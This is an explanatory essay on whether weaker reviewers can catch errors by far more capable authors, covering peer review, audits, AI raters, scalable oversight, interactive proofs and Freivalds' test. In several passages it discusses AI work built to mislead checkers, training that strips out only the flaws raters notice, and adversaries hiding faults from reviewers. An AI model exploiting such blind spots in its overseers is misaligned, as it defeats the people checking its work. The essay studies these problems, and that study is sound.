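# Can less capable reviewers reliably catch errors made by far more capable experts?

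## What it means to check the work of a more capable author

People often have to approve work that they could not have produced. A referee for a scientific journal may know less about a paper's subject than the scientists who wrote it, and an auditor must vouch for the accounts of a business that other people run. Whether such reviewers catch mistakes is an old question, and researchers can measure how well referees and auditors have done. The question has recently become urgent in AI safety. Companies that plan to hand research to AI systems also plan to have people check the results, but in parts of mathematics and physics the systems already outperform most of the people available to check them.

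The *author* is the person or AI system that produced the work, and the *checker* is whoever looks for errors in it. The *capability gap* is how far the author exceeds the checker in the knowledge and skill that the work requires. This gap depends on the task as well as the pair. For example, a Nobel laureate in physics may be poor at checking a tax return.

In the autumn of 2026, five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, undertook to review a proof by a far more capable author, an OpenAI system, before its release. The system had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object, a problem that had been open for decades. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version was 1,147 pages long.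 The proof was also written in Lean, a language in which a small computer program can check every step of an argument.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that, once a computer had confirmed the formal proof, the remaining difficulty was to make sure that OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. The committee therefore compared the definitions and the statement of the problem with those that physicists and mathematicians ordinarily use, as Douglas and colleagues had explained in an earlier statement. It found that the formal theorem OpenAI had initially offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

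People who had not been able to prove the theorem caught a real weakness in how the author had stated it. But few checkers work under such favorable conditions. These were about as well qualified as checkers get, they had several weeks, and a computer had already done the line-by-line work.

### What checkers see and what they must decide

A journal referee normally sees only the manuscript and any supplements the authors attached. The referee doesn't see the laboratory or the abandoned analyses, and often doesn't see the raw data either. The referee then writes a report advising the editor to accept the paper, return it for revision or reject it. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of reviewers, the median time was 4 hours for a first review, with the middle half of answers between 3 and 6, and 2 hours for reviewing a revised paper. *A billion-dollar donation* cites older surveys that give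 between 5 and 8.5 hours. Referees reported all these figures themselves, and people tend to overestimate how long they work. Evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research outside the journals, spend longer. Reinstein (2025), in *Inside The Unjournal*, reported a median of 8 hours and a range from 3 to 32. Even 32 hours is far less than the months that authors spend on a typical paper.

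An auditor gets more access than a referee and a more specific question to answer. *AS 1000*, a standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for audits in the United States, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor weighs evidence for and against the managers' assertions and may not presume that the managers are either honest or dishonest. A large audit takes a team weeks or months. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor must either disclaim an opinion or resign. Referees have no such formal option, though they can decline the invitation or tell the editor which parts they could not judge.

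Of all reviewers, people who rate the output of AI systems usually have the least information to judge by. A rater sees a request and one or more answers, often has only minutes, and must score the answers or say which is better. Developers then train the model towards what raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Raters also cannot always decline a task. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (December 2024) reports that contractors rating Google's Gemini model could once skip requests far outside their expertise. Google then allegedly withdrew that option and told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note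 that they lacked expertise in the field.

Errors that raters miss also have wider effects than those a referee misses. A referee's oversight leaves one paper wrong, but if raters repeatedly overlook the same kind of mistake, training rewards it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper on AI systems that help people find faults in AI-written code, warns that strong optimisation against such systematic flaws in rating could produce dangerous behaviour.

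### Three meanings of "less capable"

A checker may have less knowledge, less skill, or less time and access than the author. Knowledge means the facts, methods and earlier results the work draws on. Skill is the ability to carry the reasoning through, which a reader can lack even if they know every definition in a proof. Time and access include the hours available, the raw data, the instruments and the chance to run the code. The PCAOB defines an auditor's competence as "knowledge, skill, and ability", which leaves out time and access. The capability gap defined above also leaves them out, because even a checker who is more capable than the author can be short of time or data.

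A checker can lack one of these and have the others. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading an OpenAI proof in quantum information, a subject Yuen knows well, and admits to having "no idea" whether some wider theory would have made its central step obvious, or what else the technique might prove. Yuen questioned ChatGPT for an hour, got answers in a mix of jargon from several specialties, and ended by appealing to experts familiar with such calculations. General ability and diligence did not make up for the particular knowledge Yuen lacked.

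Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied people who lacked knowledge separately from people who lacked only time. The first group answered multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions require specialist knowledge. A different group answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer those after reading the story, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the experimenters allowed only 5. Both groups had to rely on an AI assistant that was often wrong.

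That experiment shows how loosely a label such as "non-expert" fits. Each group had five members, and Bowman and colleagues left one person out of each group's results. Working alone, the person left out of the exam group scored 84%, compared with 57% for the others, and the person left out of the story group scored 89%, compared with 49%. Both beat the AI model's best result, so in their case there was no gap in capability to study.

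A checker can also be weaker than the author overall but have something the author lacks. *Confirmation bias* (2026), a conference paper that reanalysed earlier work on overseeing AI, found that human judges had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge that the models they were judging lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A good result from a nominally weaker checker is therefore ambiguous unless we know what advantages the checker had.

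The reason a referee missed an error can also be unclear. The referee may not have known the method, may have found the argument too intricate to follow, or may have had only four hours and no access to the data. More time will help a specialist who was rushed, but it may do very little for someone who cannot follow the argument.

### What "reliably" means

Two rates describe how well a checker does. The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that the checker reports; statisticians call it sensitivity. The *false alarm rate* is the share of the sound items that the checker wrongly reports as errors, which equals one minus what statisticians call specificity. Neither means much without the other. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and the checker objects to every one:

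| | Checker reports an error | Checker reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is wrong (10)** | 10 | 0 |
| **Claim is sound (90)** | 90 | 0 |

The checker objects to all 10 wrong claims and all 90 correct ones, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%. After the check, the reader still knows only that one claim in ten is wrong. In general, an objection multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. The odds therefore stay the same when the two rates are equal, as they are for a checker who tosses a coin over each claim.

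A checker who detects 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of sound claims would object to 17 of the same 100 claims, rightly in 8 cases and wrongly in 9. Of the 83 claims that pass, 2 are wrong. The risk of error in a claim that passes has therefore fallen from 10% to about 2.4%, which helps someone choosing which claims to use. It helps little when the claims are steps in an argument that fails if any step is wrong, because two wrong steps remain.

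At the same rates, this checker raises more false alarms for each error it finds when errors are rarer. If one item in a thousand is wrong, it will raise about 125 false alarms per error found. UK AISI also points out that people struggle to keep paying attention when they watch a stream of items that are nearly all fine.

When an author rarely makes mistakes, most of a reviewer's objections can be wrong even if the reviewer rejects few correct answers. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes how Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished calculations from other physicists and used the contributors' own solutions as the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the problems according to that key. When they showed the model the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors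 in the human work, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. Grading by the key had therefore rejected about five of 49 correct answers, a false alarm rate of roughly 10%, which would be tolerable in most settings. But because the model had made only one mistake, nearly all the objections were wrong.

The share of objections that are right differs from either rate, and studies of peer review can measure it most easily. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI reviews, reports a share of 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79.1% for the lowest-rated. Reviewers who are right in nine out of ten objections may still miss most of the errors. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing how many errors the work contains, which is why experimenters plant errors in papers before sending them to reviewers.

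A reliable checker has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate for errors that would change the decision. How high and how low those rates must be depends on the case. A checker who corrects a proof's punctuation but misses a false lemma has not done well. Auditors use the word "material" to restrict their work in the same way.

### Why human checkers serve as evidence about AI

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. Two definitions are in use, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes both. The older one, from 2016, concerns a shortage of time and defines the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues focus instead on a shortage of knowledge and skill, and define the problem as supervising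 systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposals break a judgement that is too hard for a person into easier ones that a person can make dependably, for instance by using a second AI system as an assistant or having two systems argue opposite sides. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

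These methods are hard to test because someone must know the right answers to count the errors a checker missed. If a system were far more capable than every expert, nobody would know them, except on problems that a computer can settle. Raju's answer key failed for this reason. When the gap is between people, a specialist can identify afterwards what a layperson missed. Bowman and colleagues based their experiment on sandwiching, a proposal by Ajeya Cotra that makes use of this. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. A method that consistently succeeds on the first attempt might then deserve some trust where no expert can do the grading.

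Journals, audit firms and universities have in effect long run a looser version of this test, in which later experts, replications and scandals show how well the reviewers did. Their record is much larger than anything AI researchers have collected, but much less tidy. Boudreau, who in 2026 reviewed the published randomised experiments inside working peer review systems, notes that causal research on peer review is limited, despite its influence over money and reputation in science.

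There are three main views of what the record shows. The first is that checking is easier than doing, so a checker who is much less capable than an author can still catch the author's mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes advantage of this. The second is that weaker checkers miss the errors that matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this worry to AI safety research done by AI, which might look compelling but contain critical errors that nobody notices. The third is that we should study groups rather than lone checkers, because a group can check work that none of its members could check alone. Proponents of these views disagree about how many errors checkers find in practice and whether they find fewer as the capability gap widens. They also disagree about which errors persist, how much harm people do by accepting a claim because of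 who made it, which aids help a weaker checker, and whether any of the human record carries over to AI.

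## The case that checking is easier than doing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should produce most of the research on making AI safe while people concentrate on judging it. This plan saves labour only if judging research is easier than producing it. Leike argued that checking is easier than doing, and called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains".

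Many of Leike's examples come from everyday life. Football fans who could never play professionally can tell which side is winning. Shoppers who couldn't build a phone can tell which of two has the longer battery life. Employers spend far less time appraising work than their staff spend doing it, and if the appraisals carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random. Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine. Shoppers can't tell whether a food supplement contains what the label promises, because that takes laboratory equipment, and as a result many poor supplements are sold. A flawed research paper is more like a poor supplement than a football match, because the fault doesn't show in ordinary use.

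For research, Leike relied on an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The experiment does show that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but it doesn't show that they find the errors, because two committees that overlook the same mistake can still agree.

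Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, put the claim more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people couldn't verify what a powerful AI system proposed, including its contributions to safety research. When readers asked for examples, Christiano named several fields, though he admitted that he had personal experience of only a few. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it, and an engineer can test a quantum computer without knowing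 how to build one.

Christiano attached conditions to some of these examples. Judging a machine learning result takes more data than the paper usually contains, such as the code or an independent replication. Reviewing software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can run the program and the programmer provides explanations and good tests. The mediocre computer scientist is still a computer scientist, so the capability gap in that example is modest. Recognising a good idea is also a different skill from noticing a false step in the argument for it.

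Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the narrower claim that the advantage varies from task to task. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading the code line by line. But whoever writes the key or the tests needs to understand the problem.

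### Answers that carry a certificate

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim. Some answers come with a *certificate*, extra material that makes them quick to check. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks someone else to recover them from the product. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that finding the two primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second.

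NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning a proof that can be checked quickly. The certificate's length and the time needed to check it may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and no certificate may pass the check when the true answer is "no". For example, "can this map be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match?" is in NP because a finished colouring proves that the answer is "yes". Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some questions in NP can't be solved comparably fast. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for those questions, however clever the solver.

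The guarantee covers only "yes" answers. A colouring proves that three colours are enough, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove they aren't. Software reviewers often face the same imbalance. A novice can prove that a program has a bug by running an input that crashes it, but there is generally no equally short way to show that a program has no bugs, which is what someone deciding whether to approve it usually wants to know.

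Where a certificate does exist, even a very large capability gap may not matter. The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, concerned maps that polynomials define from a space to itself. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the help of the company's model Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the map:

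F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),  y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a student can confirm with some patient algebra. Arithmetic with fractions is then enough to show that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the result by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

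### Questioning an author one does not trust

A checker who has no certificate can sometimes ask questions instead. Suppose a man who can't tell two wines apart wants to know whether a taster can. He picks one at random, pours it out of sight, and asks the taster which it is. If the wines are identical, the taster can only guess, and has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten right in a row. After ten right answers, the man can be confident that the wines differ, even though he can't taste the difference.

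An *interactive proof* generalises this procedure. A checker with limited computing power puts questions, usually random ones, to an author with far more. The procedure must allow an honest author to convince the checker of a true claim, and must give any author, whatever their strategy, only a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one, so the checker needn't trust the author.

Around 1990 Adi Shamir and others proved that such questioning can check claims well beyond NP, assuming that NP does not already contain everything that can be checked this way. For example, it can establish that one player can force a win in certain games, even when the full winning strategy would be far too long to write down. The early constructions could require enormous work from an honest author. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed interactive proofs in which a server runs a computation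 for a client and then proves that the result is right. The server does a feasible amount of work, and the client's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, used related methods to show that a checker doesn't have to read all of a proof. They started from proofs too long for any one person, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which ran to an estimated 15,000 pages. Their procedure rewrites a formal proof so that a checker can sample it at random and will probably notice if the theorem is false. The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, and even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm under 300. They wrote that in this arrangement "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers",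 which don't have to be trustworthy themselves.

This method requires somewhat more work from the author, because the rewritten proof is longer than the original. Someone must also state the theorem formally, including its definitions, and encode that statement with an error-correcting code, a redundant format in which any two different messages differ in many places. Babai and colleagues explained that without the code, the author could supply a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker who reads only small samples would not notice. The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had to guard against a similar danger.

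### Freivalds' test in full

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest examples of cheap checking in 1977. An author supplies three square tables of numbers, or matrices, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that C = AB. The ordinary way to check is to multiply A by B again, which takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test avoids this:

1. Once the author has committed to C, choose a list r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
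2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so the whole test takes about 3n². When n is 1,000, that is 3 million steps instead of a billion.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) and (AB)r are equal for every r. A small case shows what happens to a wrong one. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose that the author writes 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

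| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The test catches the error half the time, and it catches any wrong C at least that often. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has some nonzero entry d, say in row j and column k. With the other digits of r held fixed, changing the k-th digit from 0 to 1 changes the j-th number in Dr by exactly d, so at most one of the two choices can make that number zero. C passes only if every number in Dr is zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent tests with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 tests together take only about 6% as many steps as multiplying the matrices again.

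So a correct C never fails, and 20 tests catch a wrong C more than 99.9999% of the time, however clever its author is. But the author must not learn r in advance, because anyone who knows r can easily write a wrong C that passes.

Guarantees of this kind rest on three assumptions. First, there is a fixed criterion of correctness, here C = AB. Second, the author supplies whatever the check needs: a finished C here, a certificate for a problem in NP, or answers to the checker's questions in an interactive proof. Third, the checker carries out every step without error. Computers come close to this, unlike tired referees.

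### A checker who makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop the assumption that the checker is faultless. In their model, a person questions a language model about one fixed claim and carries out a prescribed check in each round. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the passed checks together provide enough evidence.

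Two bounds describe each round. The first, q, is the most likely that a false claim is to pass a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, c, is the least likely that the person is to carry it out correctly. A false claim fails at least when the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, which has a probability of at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes a round with probability at most

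1 − c(1 − q).

For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If a person does the arithmetic for a round correctly nine times in ten, a wrong product passes that round with probability at most 0.55, instead of 0.5, and passes 20 rounds less than once in 150,000 attempts. The larger problem is that the person's slips can make correct work look wrong. Even if the language model answers every question properly, a correct product's guaranteed chance of passing all 20 rounds is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

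More checking is therefore not always better. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 20-by-20 matrices, in which the reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Five rounds of Freivalds' test meet both targets, while four accept too many false claims and six reject too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices once, with the same total effort, narrowly misses the first target by accepting 6.2% of false claims. But they chose the figures for human reliability as illustrations, and direct multiplication also meets both targets if they halve the mental load they assumed for it.

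In their other, less encouraging example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one of its 100 requirements at random in each round. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check will usually miss it. An organiser who is right nine times in ten would need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, and the guaranteed chance of a good schedule passing that many is close to zero. Freivalds' test does better because at least half of all possible tests can reveal a single wrong entry in the matrix, compared with one in 100 for a single broken requirement.

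No people took part in the study, so nobody yet knows what c is for human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a smaller AI model questioned a larger one without prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Questioning a stronger author seems to do little good when the questioner can't tell a sound reply from one that only seems plausible.

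### What remains to be shown

Checking ordinary research may be more like checking the conference schedule than checking the matrix product. A long paper can contain a mistaken assumption in one paragraph while the rest looks sound, and referees have no complete list of requirements to sample at random. Often there is no agreed criterion either. Leike has since written that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that judging it takes research taste. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that people can evaluate conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak method. Leike also conceded in 2022 that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work.

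The theorems show that a weak checker can catch a much stronger author's errors when the work has the right structure. They don't establish how much research has that structure, or how much more authors could rewrite to have it. For the rest, the hopeful view depends on whether reviewers actually find the mistakes.

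## The case that the most important errors escape weaker checkers

Doubters accept that a weak checker can catch a strong author's errors when the work comes with a certificate, but they argue that most important work has none, and that checkers then find only the kinds of error they already know to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that if he picked any object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually discover a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to remove flaws that buyers don't see. Wentworth expects that if people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, the work will likewise be good in the respects that people can judge and bad in others that matter, because people don't "know what to pay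 attention to".

One of Wentworth's readers reported the opposite experience, mostly finding clever design choices when looking into popular products. And an unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator doesn't show that its owner could have built a better one. Wentworth's household examples are evidence that checking is hard, but Christiano had claimed only that doing is harder. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on a piece of research needs to know whether the check will catch its errors, even if writing the research would have been harder.

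### Wentworth's argument from computer science

Wentworth had earlier argued against the general principle in a short post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He observes that people often take the principle from puzzles such as passwords, which are hard to guess and easy to test. These puzzles belong to NP, where answers are easy to check by definition. So the principle amounts only to the claim that checking is easier than doing where checking is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim". Outside NP, he argues, checking can be harder than doing. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

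To prove that last statement, suppose someone had written a program H that always determined correctly whether a program stops or runs forever. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H outputs. It runs forever if H outputs "stops", and it stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist.

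Several readers objected that Wentworth's comparison was unfair, because the programmer writes one program of their own choosing while the checker has to handle every program that anyone might write. One commenter compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The builder can make a 12-inch pile. A checker needs precise instruments only if the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, and can then ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back, or demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow.

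But a checker will send work back only after noticing a reason to doubt it. Another commenter replied that checking is hard because the checker must rule out every bad case, and an adversary can search for one that will fool the checker. Such an adversary would not submit work that looked borderline. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, a reader distinguished work that leaves the checker unsure from work that the checker is wrongly sure about. The checker can reject unclear work or ask for an explanation, so the danger lies in false confidence. The reader thought such confidence was rare among good software reviewers but gave no figures.

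A more technical defence of the principle is that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can never be harder than finding it, if the checker may choose the method, because the checker can always ignore the author's submission and solve the problem the author's way. This is correct, but it doesn't help a checker who is less capable than the author, because solving the problem that way requires the author's ability.

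How well a weaker reviewer can check a claim also depends on what the author supplies with it. Confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes is easy if the author supplies the primes, and usually very hard otherwise. For other questions, even an honest author can't supply anything that makes checking so easy. One commenter gives the example of confirming that a plan contains no hidden message with catastrophic consequences, which the plan itself doesn't prove. Some claims can't be settled from the text by any reader. Readers of a paper on how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but they can't determine from the paper alone whether the result is right. An expert with access only to the paper would have the same problem.

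Defenders of the hopeful view reasonably replied that a security flaw in software may be extremely hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so a checker could have an AI system do the searching. One of them challenged the doubters to produce a flaw that people couldn't recognise even after an explanation. This commenter had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once shown where it was. A doubter answered that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so the lack of examples proves little. That goes too far, because a successful attack shows that the flaw was real, whether or not anybody followed the explanation. A better answer is that a checker who repairs every fault that others point out still doesn't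 know whether any remain.

The two sides also wanted checks to do different things. A doubter said that if missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that people can delegate work safely enough if fraud has a meaningful chance of exposure. That chance may well deter fraud, but it can't deter mistakes that the author doesn't know about.

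### Whether judging takes the same skill as doing

The psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to judge whether it was done well. Grammar is their clearest example. A writer who doesn't know a rule will break it, and won't notice when somebody else does. If research is like grammar, less capable reviewers lack the skills they need to catch an expert's errors.

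Kruger and Dunning's best-known finding is about how people judge themselves. Cornell undergraduates took tests of humour, logic or grammar and then estimated how well they had done. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

In one part of their research, Kruger and Dunning asked students to judge other people's work. They gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test, and four to six weeks later invited back the 17 in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student estimated how many answers were right in each of five completed tests, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the whole group. The correlation between these estimates and the true scores averaged 0.66 among the top students and 0.37 among the bottom students. The top students' estimates were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the bottom students'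 by about 3.5.

Weaker students judged their peers less accurately, but their judgments still had some value. The experiment was small, and a detection rate can't be calculated because the students gave only total scores. Kruger and Dunning also didn't report whether the weaker students were least accurate when grading the best tests, as a widening capability gap would predict. That pattern is plausible because people who mark by their own answers will reject a stronger student's answer when the stronger student is right and they are wrong. This happened when GPT-6 Astra was graded against Raju's human answer key.

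Researchers have disputed the finding about self-assessment ever since. If people have little idea how well they did and most guess "somewhat above average", the worst performers will greatly overestimate themselves and the best will be close or slightly too modest, even if everyone has equal insight. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Claessens and colleagues that shows this pattern. More than 2,000 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10.

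Luck in the test adds to the effect. Some of the lowest scorers had a bad day, so their self-estimates exceed their scores. Kruger and Dunning knew about this problem, called regression to the mean, and replied that it should have distorted the top and bottom groups equally, whereas the bottom group's estimates were much further off. But a general tendency to guess high would also produce that imbalance. Kruger and Dunning also answered with their fourth study, in which they gave some students a short course in logic and found that better skills helped students recognise their limitations.

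McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ran a more careful test with 151 students and graduates, who chose between two solutions to each visual puzzle. The first 48 puzzles measured their skill, and in the next 90 they also rated their confidence in every answer. Using separate puzzles kept luck in the first set from distorting the comparison. The familiar pattern came overwhelmingly from differences in performance, and poor performers were less confident than good ones, as they should have been. However, poor performers' confidence ratings distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers. They had less information to go on, though they used it as efficiently as anybody else.

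The part of Kruger and Dunning's claim that has held up matters more for checking than the part that hasn't. A weak checker needn't be arrogant and may rightly say "I'm not sure", but general doubt doesn't help anyone find the step of an argument to distrust. McIntosh and colleagues studied people judging their own answers, so their results apply only indirectly to checking other people's work. Dunning has since made the wider claim that people often fail to recognise high competence in others, which he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator".

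### What able authors leave behind

As authors improve, the mix of errors in their work changes, even if the checker's ability stays the same. Able authors reread their work and remove the mistakes that are easy to see, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately hard to see. The manufacturers in Wentworth's example similarly fix the faults that buyers notice and leave the others.

Suppose that every first draft contains 80 visible errors and 20 deep ones, and that the checker finds half of the visible errors and none of the deep ones. Before submitting the work, a novice author removes 40 of the visible errors and none of the deep ones, while an expert removes 76 of the visible errors and 10 of the deep ones.

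| | Novice's work | Expert's work |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors submitted | 40 | 4 |
| Deep errors submitted | 20 | 10 |
| Errors the checker finds | 20 | 2 |
| Errors the checker misses | 40 | 12 |
| Detection rate | 33% | 14% |

The detection rate falls by more than half, even though the checker is just as good as before. Yet only 12 errors get through instead of 40. If all errors are equally serious, the expert's work is the better choice and the falling rate is little cause for concern. A low detection rate therefore can't show that supervision has failed unless we also know how many errors there were to find.

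Weaker checkers help even less if the deep errors are the most harmful. Suppose a visible error does 1 unit of harm and a deep error does 100. After the check, the errors left in the novice's work do 2,020 units of harm and those left in the expert's do 1,002. The expert's work is still the better choice, but that is due almost entirely to the expert, because the checker removed only 2 of the original 1,004 units. If people trust the expert enough to use the work three times as widely, the expert's errors will do more total harm than the novice's. An expert who takes on harder problems may also make more deep errors. And if a single deep error is enough to ruin a project, it hardly matters whether 10 remain or 20.

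The checker's report also becomes more misleading when the author is more capable. A checker who believed they found half of all errors would find 20 in the novice's work and assume 20 remained, when 40 did. In the expert's work they would find 2 and assume 2 remained, when 12 did. They would therefore underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of two for the novice and six for the expert.

None of this proves that deep errors do the most harm. A slip in an obscure footnote may escape every reader and harm nobody, while a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to see and may be fatal. People also tend to discover serious errors when they use the work, if the harm comes quickly and someone can trace it to its source. One of Wentworth's readers argued that missed bugs needn't be disastrous if engineers design the surrounding system to tolerate them. The case for doubting weaker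 reviewers is strongest where a mistaken assumption affects everything built on it and the consequences take years to appear.

The selection argument applies even to honest authors, such as the expert in the example, who is trying to remove every error. Training an AI system on human ratings can have a similar effect without the system intending it, because the training removes the faults that raters notice. Some researchers also argue that AI systems' errors are harder to spot than human ones.

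### Judging the work and judging its source

Someone who can't follow a piece of work may still know a good deal about where it came from. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. If professors have written a textbook on string theory, a reader judges the output by studying the book and trying to understand its claims, and judges the process by considering the professors' reputations and how other experts reviewed the book.

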